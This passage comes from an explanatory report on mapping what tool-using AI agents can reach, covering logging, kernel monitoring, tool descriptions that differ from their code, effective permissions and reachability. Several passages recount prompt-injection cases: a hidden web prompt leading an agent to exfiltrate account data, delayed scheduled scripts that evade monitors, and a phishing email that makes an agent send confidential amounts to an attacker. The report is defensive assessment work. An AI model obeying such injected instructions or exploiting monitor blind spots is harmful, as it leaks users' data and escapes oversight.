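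Software often doesn't store these definitions. *EnvOS* (2026), an audit of agents that operate computers, allowed its agent to read files and denied it a specific list of other tools. The agent requested other tools anyway. The researchers had not recorded whether those requests succeeded or which tool definitions the model received, and they describe the missing results as permanently unavailable, so they could rule out violations only for file reads. Anyone who wants to build an inventory from logs has to decide what to store before the run.

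#### Below the level of tool calls

A log written by the agent's software can also miss much of what a call does. When the office agent calls `run_tests`, the log may show only one call and one result, while the test suite starts other programs, opens files and perhaps contacts outside servers. The assessor needs administrator access to the machine to record that activity.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the operating system's kernel. It captures the agent's messages to the model just before they are encrypted and the model's replies just after they are decrypted. It also records the files, programs and network connections that the agent's processes use. It then matches the messages to this activity using timing, shared text such as file names, and records of which process started which.

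In one test, a project's instructions led a coding agent to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent then read the machine's list of user accounts and sent it to an outside server in what looked like a build step. AgentSight recorded the whole chain, from fetching the page to sending the data. Its monitoring slowed three ordinary tasks by an average of 2.9%.

AgentSight follows only the agent's own processes and their descendants, and it links only events that occur within a fraction of a second of each other. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) show how an action can fall outside both limits. An attacker gets an agent to schedule a script, and an hour later the operating system's scheduler runs the script, which opens a connection to the attacker's machine. The agent may have exited long before. AgentLoupe labels each file the agent writes and passes the label to any process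 that later opens the file, which let it trace the connection back to the original request. In *Agent-Warden*, Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) also follow effects through files, and in a controlled test they recovered a chain of events missing from the application's own log.

For a capability map, this means that an agent able to write files and schedule jobs can act after its session ends, even if no tool description mentions it. The evidence for these monitors is still thin, because Bao and colleagues base their claim on two case studies and have not measured how often their labels spread too far or miss a link. A monitor on the employee's machine also cannot record what happens on somebody else's server. It would show that `post_comment` opened a connection to the project tracker, but not what the tracker did next.

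#### Tools that nobody has used

A trace shows only the calls an agent made, and agents rarely use most of their tools. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding-agent workloads, observed Claude using 54 tools and OpenAI's Codex using 31. The three most common tools accounted for over 80% of Claude's calls and 95% of Codex's. In *GenericAgent* (2026), Claude Code had dozens of tools, but four of them made up 92% of its calls.

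The repetition formula also works with calls in place of runs. The other 28 Codex tools account for 5% of calls, or about 0.18% each on average. If calls were independent, nearly 1,700 would be needed for a 95% chance of seeing a particular tool with that average share. In practice it may take more, because calls to the same tool tend to cluster in the same tasks.

Tools that ordinary work never needs won't appear in normal calls, no matter how many are recorded, though a prompt injection could still trigger them. An assessor could write test tasks that exercise rare tools, but would first have to know or guess that those tools exist.

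### Combining the methods

| Method | Access needed | What it adds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning the agent | A way to exchange messages | The view available to an outsider; some tools missing from the documentation | Tools that the model has not loaded or will not disclose; credentials; the tools of other agents |
| Reading the code | Source code and settings | Unused tools, approval steps and permitted paths | Tools that remote servers supply; credentials loaded at startup; which tools a given run has |
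| Logging tool calls | The agent software's logs | Proof that the agent tried to use a tool, with its arguments | Unused tools; side effects |
| Logging full requests to the model | The agent software or its network traffic | The definitions sent, including those of unused tools | What the tools do; other users' tool lists |
| Monitoring the system | Administrator access to the machine | Files, programs and connections behind each call | Unused tools; activity on remote servers |

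Combining methods helps when one finds tools that another misses. If two methods each find 80% of an agent's tools and their misses are independent, together they find 96%. Questioning the model and reading its call logs may find less than that together, because both tend to miss rarely used tools that load on demand. Questioning depends on the model mentioning a tool, and call logs depend on the model calling it. Code and full request logs complement either method better, since they can include tools the model never mentions or calls.

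An assessor of the office agent could sensibly start by logging one full request, which takes little effort and gives the tool definitions for that session. They would then search the code for tools and connections missing from the request, and monitor the machine while the agent works through a few bug reports. They would question the agent last, mainly to find out how much an outsider could learn.

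Disagreements between the methods are worth investigating. If the code registers a `delete_ticket` tool that is missing from the request, the tool may be switched off for this user but available to an administrator. If `run_tests` contacts an address that appears nowhere in the code, a test or one of its dependencies may be responsible. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest using static analysis to find the paths that a program permits, then automated tests to try to exercise them. A path that the tests fail to trigger should stay on the map as unconfirmed, because the model might still take it on another run.

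## Whether a tool does what its description says

Finding that the office agent has a tool called `search_files` does not establish what the tool does. Most inventories rely on the developer's description of the tool's behavior, and MCP has no mechanism for checking that description against the tool's code. These inventories therefore list unverified claims, and the model chooses its tools based on the same claims.

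A tool's description can be wrong by accident. Developers change code and forget to update the text, or they describe a planned feature that they never finish. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) defines this kind of mismatch and measures how often it occurs in public servers.

### Claimed and actual behaviour

Shi and colleagues treat a tool as a pair, T = (D, C). D is everything the model receives about the tool, which means its name, input schema and description. C is the code. A tool is inconsistent if

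(Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) ∨ (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim)

Φ (phi) stands for functionality, meaning what the tool does for its caller. Φ_claim is the functionality that D states or implies, and Φ_act is the functionality that C implements. Ψ (psi) stands for effects on the environment, such as changed files or data sent elsewhere. Ψ_claim is the set of effects that D discloses, and Ψ_act is the set that C produces when run. The symbol ∨ means "or", and ⊈ means "is not a subset of". So a tool fails if its claimed and actual functionality differ, or if it has any effect that D does not disclose.

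A tool's description must cover all of the tool's functionality and claim none that it lacks. It must also list every effect the tool has, but a tool can still pass if its description warns of file changes that never happen. This suits a security map, since an unnecessary warning leads to some extra caution, while a missing one hides a risk.

Shi and colleagues divide mismatches into seven types and illustrate them with a tool that searches files. The last column of the table adds the error each type would cause in a capability map copied from the tool's description.

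| Type | Description | What the code does | Effect on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | Search local files by name | Also searches cloud storage | Understates risk |
| Overclaimed functionality | Search local and cloud files by name | Searches local files only | Usually overstates risk |
| Misclaimed functionality | Search local files by name | Deletes the named file | Lists an action the agent lacks and omits one it has |
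| Ambiguous functionality | Process local files | Searches local files by name | Depends on how the reader takes it |
| Resource overconsumption | Search local files by name | Indexes the whole disk first | Understates risk |
| State mutation | Search local files by name | First gives every user full access to the folder | Understates risk |
| Data leakage | Search local files by name | Also uploads the query to a remote server | Understates risk |

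A tool description that overclaims normally wastes an assessor's time on an action the agent cannot take, but it is dangerous when the missing feature is a safeguard. Shi and colleagues found a trading tool whose description mentioned a confirmation prompt before each order, but whose code submitted orders directly. A map based on that description would include a human check that did not exist.

The types can overlap. A tool that secretly searches cloud storage also sends the query off the machine, so it could count as a data leak too.

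Suppose the code behind the office agent's `search_files` searches the whole shared drive, but its description mentions only the project folder. The wider search would be undeclared functionality. If the code searches only the project folder, the description is accurate and the tool passes, even if its service account could open the rest of the drive. That excess access is a matter of permissions, which comparing the description with the code does not measure.

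### How DCIChecker compares text with code

Shi and colleagues' program, DCIChecker, works in four steps:

1. It searches a server's Python source for tools and extracts each one's name, schema and description.
2. It collects the function that runs when the model calls the tool, plus the project's own functions that this one calls, down to three levels. It also lists sensitive operations, such as network requests and reads of environment variables, where programs often keep keys.
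3. It asks a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to compare the description with this code twice. One prompt asks whether they agree, and the other asks whether they conflict.
4. If both answers give the same verdict and the same type of mismatch, the program accepts it. Otherwise a third prompt gives the model both sets of reasons and asks for a decision.

Asking twice is necessary because the wording of the question strongly affects the answer. Shi and colleagues tested the program on 400 real tools, of which human reviewers judged 197 inconsistent. With the same model and code, the first prompt alone flagged 97 tools and the second alone flagged 250. The two answers differed for 153 tools, which then needed the third prompt.

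The full procedure flagged 200 tools as inconsistent with their descriptions, and the reviewers agreed on 192 of them, a precision of 96.00%. It flagged 192 of the 197 tools that were inconsistent, a recall of 97.46%.

The precision should carry over to the full collection, but the recall does not. Shi and colleagues built the test set from 200 tools that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 that it had passed, whereas in the full collection it passed about eight times as many as it flagged. The reviewers found five mismatches among the 200 passed tools. At that rate, DCIChecker would have missed about 380 mismatches among the 15,123 tools it passed in the full collection, compared with roughly 1,830 it correctly flagged, so recall would be about 83%. Five misses are too few for a firm estimate, and the 95% interval for the miss rate gives a recall between about 68% and 94%.

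General security scanners did much worse on the same 197 inconsistent tools. Agent Scan, a scanner made for agents and MCP servers, flagged 50, and Semgrep, a conventional code analyser, flagged 5. The comparison favours DCIChecker because its verdicts determined which tools were tested, but the scanners also did badly on mismatches that the researchers constructed. A clean security scan is therefore little evidence that a description is accurate.

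### How common mismatches are

Shi and colleagues extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. Of these, 2,170 had no description, which left 17,030 to check. DCIChecker flagged 1,907 tools, or 9.93% of all tools and 11.20% of those with a description. The second figure better reflects how often a description is misleading. Correcting it for missed mismatches would raise it to about 13%.

At least one inconsistent tool appeared in 775 servers (35.00%). The 183 servers with three or more inconsistent tools accounted for 60.30% of all cases, so an assessor who finds one bad description should check the rest of that server's tools first.

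An earlier study, *Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), analysed 10,240 servers and found substantial mismatches in about 13% of them. It compared code with each project's README and manifest files, ignored overclaiming, and counted a mismatch as substantial only when agreement fell below 80%, so the higher figure in the later study does not show that descriptions got worse. The earlier study also reports a trading server whose documentation omitted the functions for submitting and cancelling orders. A runtime inventory would still include those functions if the server lists them as tools.

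Shi and colleagues do not grade the mismatches by severity, but the types give a rough idea of how many matter for security. Overclaiming was the most common, at 35.40% of cases, and mostly makes a tool look more capable than it is. Undisclosed side effects made up 24.8% of cases, which is about 470 tools, or 2.8% of those with a description. That is a minimum, because the count puts each tool under one main type and some, such as the trading tool, fit two.

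Even the side effects vary widely in severity. One document tool saved intermediate files that its description did not mention, which mostly just uses disk space. Another tool, which was supposed to only repeat a message, added a secret key from the server's environment to its reply. Each counts as one case, so the percentage alone is a poor measure of danger.

### Declared and actual behaviour of skills

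Skills can also behave differently from their descriptions, but the two are harder to separate because a skill's text both describes behaviour and causes it. For example, the instruction "upload the result" describes the upload to a reader and may also cause an agent that loads the skill to perform it. Researchers therefore have to decide which parts of a skill count as its description.

Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, count only the metadata, such as the summary and any declared permissions. They sort behaviour into 29 capabilities, including reading credentials and sending web requests. For a skill *s*, D(*s*) is the set of capabilities in its metadata, and A(*s*) is the set in its code and instructions. This gives two kinds of mismatch:

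U(*s*) = A(*s*) \ D(*s*)

O(*s*) = D(*s*) \ A(*s*)

The backslash means "without". U(*s*) contains what the skill does but does not declare, so these mismatches make a map understate risk. O(*s*) contains what the skill declares but does not do, so these make a map overstate risk. Wu and colleagues found 250,706 mismatches, 54% of them in U(*s*).

In *Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) count all of `SKILL.md`, a skill's main instruction file, as its description, and look only for security-relevant behaviour that goes beyond it. This includes undeclared flows, where a skill passes data between operations in ways the description does not reflect. In their example, a skill described as reading files and running an analysis also takes a key from the environment and sends it to an outside server.

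*SkillConsist* (Meng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) classifies each passage of text or code as a declaration, an implementation or both. It counts any broken promise, undeclared behaviour or contradiction, whether or not it affects security.

| Study | Skills examined | Share with a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 49,943 from the OpenClaw registry | 80.0% |
| Meng and colleagues | The 500 most downloaded on ClawHub, OpenClaw's registry | 51.8% |
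| He and colleagues | 4,556 with code, from official and community collections | 9.4% |

Much of the spread probably comes from these definitions. If a skill's instructions openly tell the agent to upload a file but its summary does not mention uploading, Wu and colleagues count a mismatch and He and colleagues do not. An assessor who reads the full instruction file, and not just the summary, may therefore find much of what the summary omits with little effort. How much is unclear from these studies, because they also examined different collections of skills.

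#### How many of these are harmless

Human reviewers checked all the skills in He and colleagues' study. Besides the 9.4% that did more than their descriptions said, the reviewers found 24.3% whose descriptions were merely less detailed than the code. For example, a description might mention a summary report without giving the path where the code saves it. Leaving such details out of a map does little harm.

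Meng and colleagues found 442 mismatches across the ClawHub skills and 133 packages from a benchmark of attacks on skills. Of these, 218 were promised behaviours that the skill did not implement, 183 were contradictions, and only 41 were undeclared behaviours. A contradiction can be as minor as an export command that produces CSV files when the documentation says the default is JSON.

Meng and colleagues also ran an adapted version of He and colleagues' checker on the ClawHub skills, and it caught only 2 of the 259 inconsistent ones. The checker tests only for undisclosed security behaviour, so most mismatches in popular skills may have little to do with security. The low count may also be partly due to the adaptation making the checker less effective.

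Wu and colleagues attribute 81.1% of the mismatches they classified to oversight and 18.9% to hostile intent. Fixed rules and a language model assigned these labels, and the study's human check did not cover them. Mismatches caused by oversight can still be harmful. If a skill reads an access token without declaring it, the map has the same gap whether the author forgot to mention it or hid it. Intent matters more for deciding whether to install anything else from that author.

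#### How much depends on a model's judgement

Wu and colleagues had two other language models review a sample of the capabilities their system had reported. One model upheld 73.7% of them and the other 48.5%. From these reviews alone, it would be hard to say whether most of the findings were right.

Two human annotators were more favourable. They examined 150 mismatches from a different sample and both reached a decision on 122. They found evidence for the reported capability in 87.7% of those, or 97.5% counting 12 cases in which they agreed on what the skill did but not on which capability it was. The result supports the reported behaviour more strongly than the capability labels, although one annotator was also an author of the study. It does not cover the 28.7% of mismatches in which a skill without code declared something it apparently never did. It is doubtful whether those features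 should be called unimplemented, since the model might carry out the declared task anyway.

Models can also miss a serious mismatch even when they have the evidence. One skill for editing presentations declared only file access, but a line in its JavaScript decoded and ran a hidden command. Every 30 seconds, the command tried to give a remote machine control of the computer. Two models judged the skill safe, one on the grounds that the skill needed to decode and run code for its core function. A fixed rule flagged the skill because it decoded and ran code without declaring either.

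Fixed rules make it difficult to establish that a behaviour is undeclared, because the checker must first search everywhere the declaration could be. Meng and colleagues' program reports a missing item only after completing such a search. When they removed this requirement, false alarms rose from 278 to 5,039.

### Where reading the code is not enough

An assessor often cannot read a tool's code. Many MCP servers are available only over the network, and their operators need not publish the source. Even if an operator does publish it, outsiders usually cannot confirm that the server runs the published code.

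A local tool may also do its main work remotely. Shi and colleagues describe a tool whose description reads "Convert local PDF file to Markdown using OCR" (OCR extracts text from images), but whose code uploads the file to an external service. They treat this as a false claim that the conversion is local, though "local" could describe only the file. Either way, the description does not disclose the upload, and the code does not show whether the service keeps a copy. Wu and colleagues' analysis does not record where a skill sends data, so it cannot distinguish a request to the skill's own service from a request to an attacker.

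Reading all of a tool's code may not show what the tool will do, because its behaviour can also depend on data. The code behind `run_tests` might be one line that starts the test suite, exactly as its description says. That line runs whatever tests are in the repository, so anyone who can change those tests can change what the tool does.

Running a tool can provide some of the missing evidence. *MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes SandScope, a program that places unique marker values in files, environment variables and tool arguments, then calls the tools and searches their replies for the markers. If a marker from an environment variable comes back, the tool has read the variable and exposed its value to the model. This test could catch the message-repeating tool that leaked a key, even if nobody had read its code.

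Many servers are hard to run. SandScope completed a basic scan for 35 of 100 repositories. In a second pass, it reran 33 of those with arguments chosen based on the tools' schemas and found markers in the replies of 12. Some of these may not be leaks, because a tool that repeats its argument also returns a marker.

A scan that finds nothing is only weak evidence that a tool does what its description says. SandScope can miss data that a tool encrypts or compresses. To avoid damage, its second pass skips tools whose names or descriptions suggest that they write, delete or run things, so it would skip `run_tests`, one of the office agent's most powerful tools. A tool may also need a real account or several earlier steps before it does anything of interest.

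An assessor can also call a tool on somebody else's server with marked data, but can observe only the server's reply. If `fetch_page` ran on another company's server, a test could show that it returns the right text, but not whether the company records every address the agent visits. The map should therefore list the tool's description as an unverified claim, and the assessor should assume that the operator can retain whatever the agent sends. Even a successful test applies only to the version the assessor called, since the operator can later change the code without changing the description.

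## From tools to permissions and reachable actions

Even an accurate tool description covers only what that tool's code does. It leaves out what other code could do with the same credential, and what the agent could achieve by using several tools in sequence. An assessor needs both pieces of information to turn a list of tools into a list of reachable actions.

### Effective permission

A tool's effective permission is the set of operations that its code, its credential and its environment jointly allow:

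P = C ∩ K ∩ V

C is the set of operations that the code can request with some choice of arguments. K is the set that the receiving service accepts from that credential. V is the set allowed by the environment, which includes the operating-system account, the network rules and any approval step. The symbol ∩ means that an operation must be in all three sets.

Suppose the company's project tracker is part of the service that hosts its code, and the employee's token permits everything the employee may do there, including deleting repositories. `post_comment` cannot delete a repository because its code only sends comments, but another program with the same token can.

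| Program using the token | Code can request | Token permits | Environment allows | Effective permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `post_comment` | Comments on any ticket | Comments, code changes, deletion | Connections to the tracker | Comments on any ticket |
| A script on the employee's machine | Anything | The same | Connections to the tracker | Comments, code changes, deletion |
| The same script with no network access | Anything | The same | No connections | Nothing on the tracker |

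The map should therefore record the token's full scope separately from the tool that uses it. If the map contained only the first row, readers would not know that a repository was at risk.

A program may not even need a copy of the token. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, a 2026 study of caller identity in MCP systems, explains that servers often obtain a user's authorisation once, store it and reuse it for later calls without tying it to a particular caller. Any program that can contact such a server can use its tools with the employee's authority, but only for the operations those tools offer.

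An entry also needs to specify a target. *AgentBound* (2025), which proposes a way to restrict MCP servers, treats "read files" as a generic capability that becomes an effective permission only when someone specifies the directory and access mode. Approvals can be just as vague. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes agents that move from listing files to deleting them under the same tool permission. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends identifying whose authority a call uses, its task and its endpoint, as well as its credential.

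Credentials often grant more access than needed. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an analysis in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs attached to code repositories) had more privilege than they needed. The excess tends to persist because its holders rarely use it, but agents may use it more often. The paper also cites a study of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases when a less privileged one would have been enough.

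### Computing reachable actions

A reachable action is one that the agent can bring about through some sequence of calls, even if no single tool performs it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, points out that an attacker who manipulates an agent gains the capabilities of all its tools. Reachable actions can go beyond those capabilities, because one call can make another possible.

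*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) provides a convenient notation. Each tool *i* has a set of requirements, R_i, and a set of effects, E_i. When the agent calls a tool, its effects join the current state. To find everything the agent could reach, an assessor can apply all the permitted calls at once and repeat:

S_(k+1) = S_k ∪ ⋃ {E_i : R_i ⊆ S_k}

S_0 is the current state. The large union collects the effects of every call whose requirements the state S_k already meets. The calculation stops when a round adds nothing, and we call the result the closure. If the assessor has listed *N* possible effects, at most *N* rounds can add something, so the calculation always ends.

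The rules must include what other systems do in response to the agent. For the office agent, suppose that:

- A bot in the tracker applies any patch (a proposed code change) that an employee posts in a ticket comment, and puts the result in a test branch of the repository.
- `run_tests` downloads that branch and runs its tests on the employee's machine.
- The tools' credentials are in a settings file that the employee's account can read.
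- The code of `search_files` searches only the project folder, but its service account can open the whole drive.
- The mailbox token permits reading only.

| Round | New actions | What makes them possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read mail, project files and public web pages; comment on any ticket; run the existing tests | The five tools offer them |
| 2 | Put new code in the test branch | The bot applies patches from comments |
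| 3 | Run code of the agent's choosing | `run_tests` runs whatever is in the branch |
| 4 | Read and change the employee's files, including the settings file; contact other machines | The code runs under the employee's account |
| 5 | Delete repositories; read the rest of the shared drive | The settings file contains the token and the key |
| 6 | None | The calculation stops |

No tool offers deletion, and querying the agent's own software would not reveal the bot that deletion depends on. If the bot waited for a colleague's approval, everything from round 2 onwards would depend on that approval, and the map should record this condition.

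The closure can overestimate, because it never removes anything. Once the agent has deleted the repository, `run_tests` has nothing to run, but the calculation keeps both actions. The closure can also underestimate badly if a rule is missing. Without the rule for the bot, the calculation would stop after round 1, and the map would show an agent that can only read things and write comments.

Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, reports the benefit of this kind of calculation and the harm caused by a missing rule. A trading application contained an AI component that must never place orders. Its original safety test searched one source file for forbidden names such as `place_order`, but the application's order functions were called `_place` and `sell_qty`, and `place_order` appeared nowhere in it. Takashita wrote a checker that follows calls from the AI component through the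 rest of the program, then planted eight violations. The checker caught all eight, while the name search caught two.

The same person wrote the checker and planted the violations, so the score is less impressive than it looks. In a harder test on a second application, Takashita's checker initially reported that 3 of the application's 38 exposed functions could reach a dangerous operation, when the true number was 11. The checker had failed to follow one kind of message between parts of the program and to recognise one way of naming a software module.

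### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

The difference between the first round and the last resembles a distinction from AI auditing. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023) defines three sets of behaviour in terms of a system's affordances, meaning the resources and opportunities around it.

- **Absolute capabilities** are what the system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. A model in cold storage still has the absolute capability to act as a chatbot, though nobody can chat with it until someone loads it.
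- **Contextual capabilities** are what it could do right now, with its current affordances in its current context. A system that knows how to browse the web lacks this contextual capability if it has no internet access.
- **Reachable capabilities** are its contextual capabilities plus what it could do with any affordances it could eventually make available from where it is. A model that cannot add two six-digit numbers may be able to browse to a calculator and add them there.

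If the model can write a working patch and script, deleting a repository is a reachable capability for the office agent, but not a contextual one. The condition is needed because Sharkey and colleagues count only behaviour the system can produce, whereas the closure is based only on access. A weak model might never get past round 2. If the set of rules is complete, the closure is therefore an upper limit on what any model in that position could do, and it remains valid if the company installs a stronger one.

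New affordances don't change a system's absolute capabilities but can enlarge the other two sets, so Sharkey and colleagues recommend auditing decisions that add affordances. Such decisions can be hard to spot. Whoever installed the tracker's bot gave the office agent a route to the employee's files, perhaps without knowing that the agent existed.

### Can a program always work out what is reachable?

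The calculation for the office agent ended because the list of possible effects was fixed in advance. Real systems can create new accounts, files and tokens and then grant permissions to them, so the list can keep growing. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied this problem in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976).

The model represents a computer system as a table of rights. Each row belongs to a subject, such as a running program, and each column to an object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object, such as the right to read it. To change the table, a command first checks that certain rights are present, then adds or removes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For example, a command might let a file's owner give another program the right to read it.

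The safety question is whether some sequence of commands from a given starting table can put a particular right into a cell that lacked it. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this for every system and starting table.

Their proof builds a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer with an endless tape, inside the table. Each subject represents one cell of the tape, and its rights represent the symbol in that cell and the machine's state. Commands imitate the machine's moves and create a new subject whenever the machine needs more tape. One chosen right enters the table exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can predict whether an arbitrary Turing machine will reach its final state, so none can answer the safety question in general.

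The answer changes with the commands a system allows.

| Restriction on the system | Can an algorithm always decide safety? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| Commands never delete or destroy anything | No |
| Commands never create anything | Yes, but it may take impractically long |
| Each command performs a single operation | Yes |
| The particular system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder described in 1976 | Yes, in time proportional to the system's size |

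The second row comes from later work by Harrison and Ruzzo, as summarised in Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*. The last row comes from O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found an error in the 1976 analysis of single-operation commands and offered a correction. The proof of the general result does not rely on that analysis.

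The result means that no capability-mapping program can give an exact answer for every possible installation if agents can create accounts or other agents and pass permissions to them. Harrison and colleagues point out that people can still settle individual cases and restricted classes of system, so a particular agent's reach may be knowable.

An assessor can still compute a cautious overestimate by treating all newly created accounts as one account and ignoring every removal of rights. The list of possible effects is then finite again, so the closure ends. It may include some routes to a right that do not exist, but it will include every real one, because a command in this model can require that a right be present but never that it be absent.

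*SoK* goes further than this and argues that undecidability makes it impossible to quantify an agent's risk in advance. But an overestimate of what an agent can reach is still possible, and it may be good enough to show that the agent cannot reach the payment system. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) finds a similar limit for the rules that people write to control agents. If the rules can use two counters that can be increased, decreased and tested for zero, no algorithm can always determine whether a forbidden state is reachable. A more limited rule language avoids this problem and can still require authentication before access or cap how much the agent sends to each recipient.

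### The argument from code execution

In round 3, the office agent became able to run code of its choosing. The table counts this as one new action, but it covers a great many. There is a general argument that no list of actions can be complete for such an agent:

1. The agent can write a program and get it to run.
2. A program can carry out any sequence of operations that its account and credentials permit, including sequences that nobody has thought of.
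3. There is no longest sequence, so the number of sequences is infinite and any finite list omits some.
4. Listing only the harmful behaviours and checking each program against the list would not work either. Programs with very different text can behave identically, and no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it behaves like a given harmful one.
5. So no finite list of actions is complete, and no automatic check can sort every program correctly into harmful and harmless.

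The fourth premise follows from Rice's theorem, a standard result about what programs can determine about other programs. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) applies the theorem to agents with an example called a relay. The agent runs a harmless program, then runs a dangerous one if the harmless program finishes. Predicting whether the agent is safe therefore requires predicting whether the harmless program finishes, and for some programs no algorithm can do that for every input.

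Real computers have limited memory and time. Franco and Gershenson show that under these limits the question becomes decidable but PSPACE-complete. It is therefore among the hardest problems that can be solved with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, and no known method solves every case quickly.

The argument is sound, but it establishes less than it may seem to. The third premise treats every sequence of operations as a separate action. An assessor usually cares about effects, and ten thousand different scripts that delete a repository all have the same effect. The fourth premise rules out a check that is right about every program, but a company could still use a more cautious check, such as allowing only programs it has already reviewed. This would block many harmless programs.

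Franco and Gershenson also count a run as unsafe as soon as the agent asks for a dangerous program, even if the program could not do any damage. A script that tries to delete every repository deletes nothing without a token that the tracker accepts. An assessor may therefore be able to work out what the agent can damage without predicting which programs it will run.

### Mapping the boundary

When an agent can run any code, C contains every operation, so the formula for effective permission reduces to P = K ∩ V. The assessor can then map the limits on the agent's actions instead of the actions themselves, by listing the files the account can open, the network addresses it can contact and the credentials it can read. The direct effects of any program the agent runs must stay within those limits.

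The boundary entry for `run_tests` might read: "any program, under the employee's account, with access to all that account's files, any internet address, the tracker token, the mailbox token and the drive key". This short entry covers scripts that nobody has imagined, and it is more informative to the company than a list of a hundred example scripts.

Takashita offers some evidence that the boundary matters more than the list of tools. He asked a commercial coding agent to list every tool it had in one session and sort them by ten kinds of effect. Of its 143 tools, 43 were available from the start and 100 loaded on demand. The first 43 already covered all ten kinds.

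One of the 43 tools was a shell, which runs commands typed as text. The shell alone could write files, start processes, contact the network, change the repository and read secrets from its environment, so removing every other tool that had these five effects would not have prevented any of them. The other five effects were changing external services, publishing, contacting people, starting other agents and scheduling future actions. The shell could not produce these because each required a credential it did not have. These results come from one session, in which the agent classified its own tools from their descriptions, so the exact split may not be reliable.

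A boundary can also be too coarse to be useful. "Can contact the tracker" is a correct entry for the office agent, but it leaves out the bot that turns comments into code. For each service inside the boundary, the assessor has to find out which operations the service accepts and what they trigger.

The more serious objection is that someone has to verify the boundary. If "no internet access" comes only from a design document, it is as unchecked as a tool's description. An assessor who maps the boundary has fewer claims to check than one who lists actions, but a single wrong claim can cause them to miss any number of actions.

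### How often assumed limits are wrong

Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that some test environments had internet access when both the company and its evaluation partner believed they had none. The company said that checking all access paths beforehand could have helped.

Flaws in an agent's software can also defeat a limit. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, audited the source code that connects the model to the machine in agents such as OpenClaw. Every component of these agents runs with all the privileges of the user who starts the agent. If the component that loads skills has a flaw, no internal barrier stops an attacker from using that flaw to reach the user's files.

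Zhang and colleagues collected 446 published security advisories for OpenClaw, covering about three and a half months. The largest class was authorisation bypass, in which someone gets past a check on who may do what, with 77 advisories. Another 31 involved path traversal, where a crafted file path leads outside the permitted folder, and 15 involved links that redirect a file operation elsewhere. In all these classes, a limit was documented or coded but could be bypassed.

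The advisories show that limits can fail, but not what any current installation can reach. They cover one product, and its developers have already fixed the flaws they describe. Zhang and colleagues also wrote rules for finding such flaws automatically. With the better of two analysers, the rules detected 163 of 217 flaws (75.1%) that had not been used to write them. Any warning in a file changed by the fix counted as a detection. On OpenClaw's current code, only 6 of 50 sampled warnings were correct. An assessor could use the rules to decide where to look, but a lack of warnings would not verify that the limits hold.

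Many MCP servers would give an agent broad access even if every limit worked as intended. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the security vendor Reco analysed 500 servers in 2026 and found that exactly half could run shell commands directly. More than eight in ten could read or write local files, and about three-quarters could make outbound network calls. Someone who installs a server for one narrow job may therefore be adding a tool that can run any program.

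Reco sells security products for AI agents, so it benefits from alarming numbers. Its figures also describe only what the servers' code can request (C in the formula). A server that can run shell commands is much less dangerous in an isolated environment without credentials than on an employee's laptop.

Reco also reports that 62% of agents combine command execution, file access and outbound connections in a single package. Only 50% of the 500 servers could run shell commands, so the 62% cannot be a share of those servers under the same definition. It may refer to a different group of programs or use a broader definition of command execution.

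An assessor can check part of a boundary directly by running a harmless program where the agent's code runs. For the office agent, the program could try to open a file outside the project folder and contact a server that the company owns. If either attempt succeeds, that limit does not exist. If an attempt fails, the assessor has ruled out only that route, and another way to reach the same file may still work.

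## Risk that arises from combinations of tools

An assessor who rates tools one at a time can approve every tool and still end up with an agent that leaks data. In the office agent, `search_files` only reads internal documents and `post_comment` only publishes text. With both tools, the agent can copy an internal document into a ticket that customers read, because the model can put the result of one call into the arguments of the next.

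*Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem with two skills that are harmless alone, one that reads an Outlook inbox and one that sends email. The test inbox held a message with confidential contract amounts and a phishing message that asked for the audit correspondence and named the skill to send it with. The user asked the agent only to check the mail and handle what was needed, and the agent emailed the contract amounts to the attacker. When the researchers removed the sending skill and repeated the test, the agent refused to send the data.

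The closure computation would find such a leak if somebody had written out what every call requires and produces. A quicker check is to label each tool with a few properties and look for dangerous combinations of labels.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The best-known check of this kind comes from Simon Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), a blog post by the developer who coined the term "prompt injection". It names three properties:

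- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for text or images that an attacker controls to reach the model
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out

When an AI system can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can send data out, a prompt injection can make the model read the private data and send it to an attacker. The injection won't work every time, but the attacker can keep rewording the instructions. For this reason, Simon Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, and advises people who mix tools from different sources to avoid combining all three capabilities. Vendors have fixed most published cases in their own products by blocking the route for sending data out.

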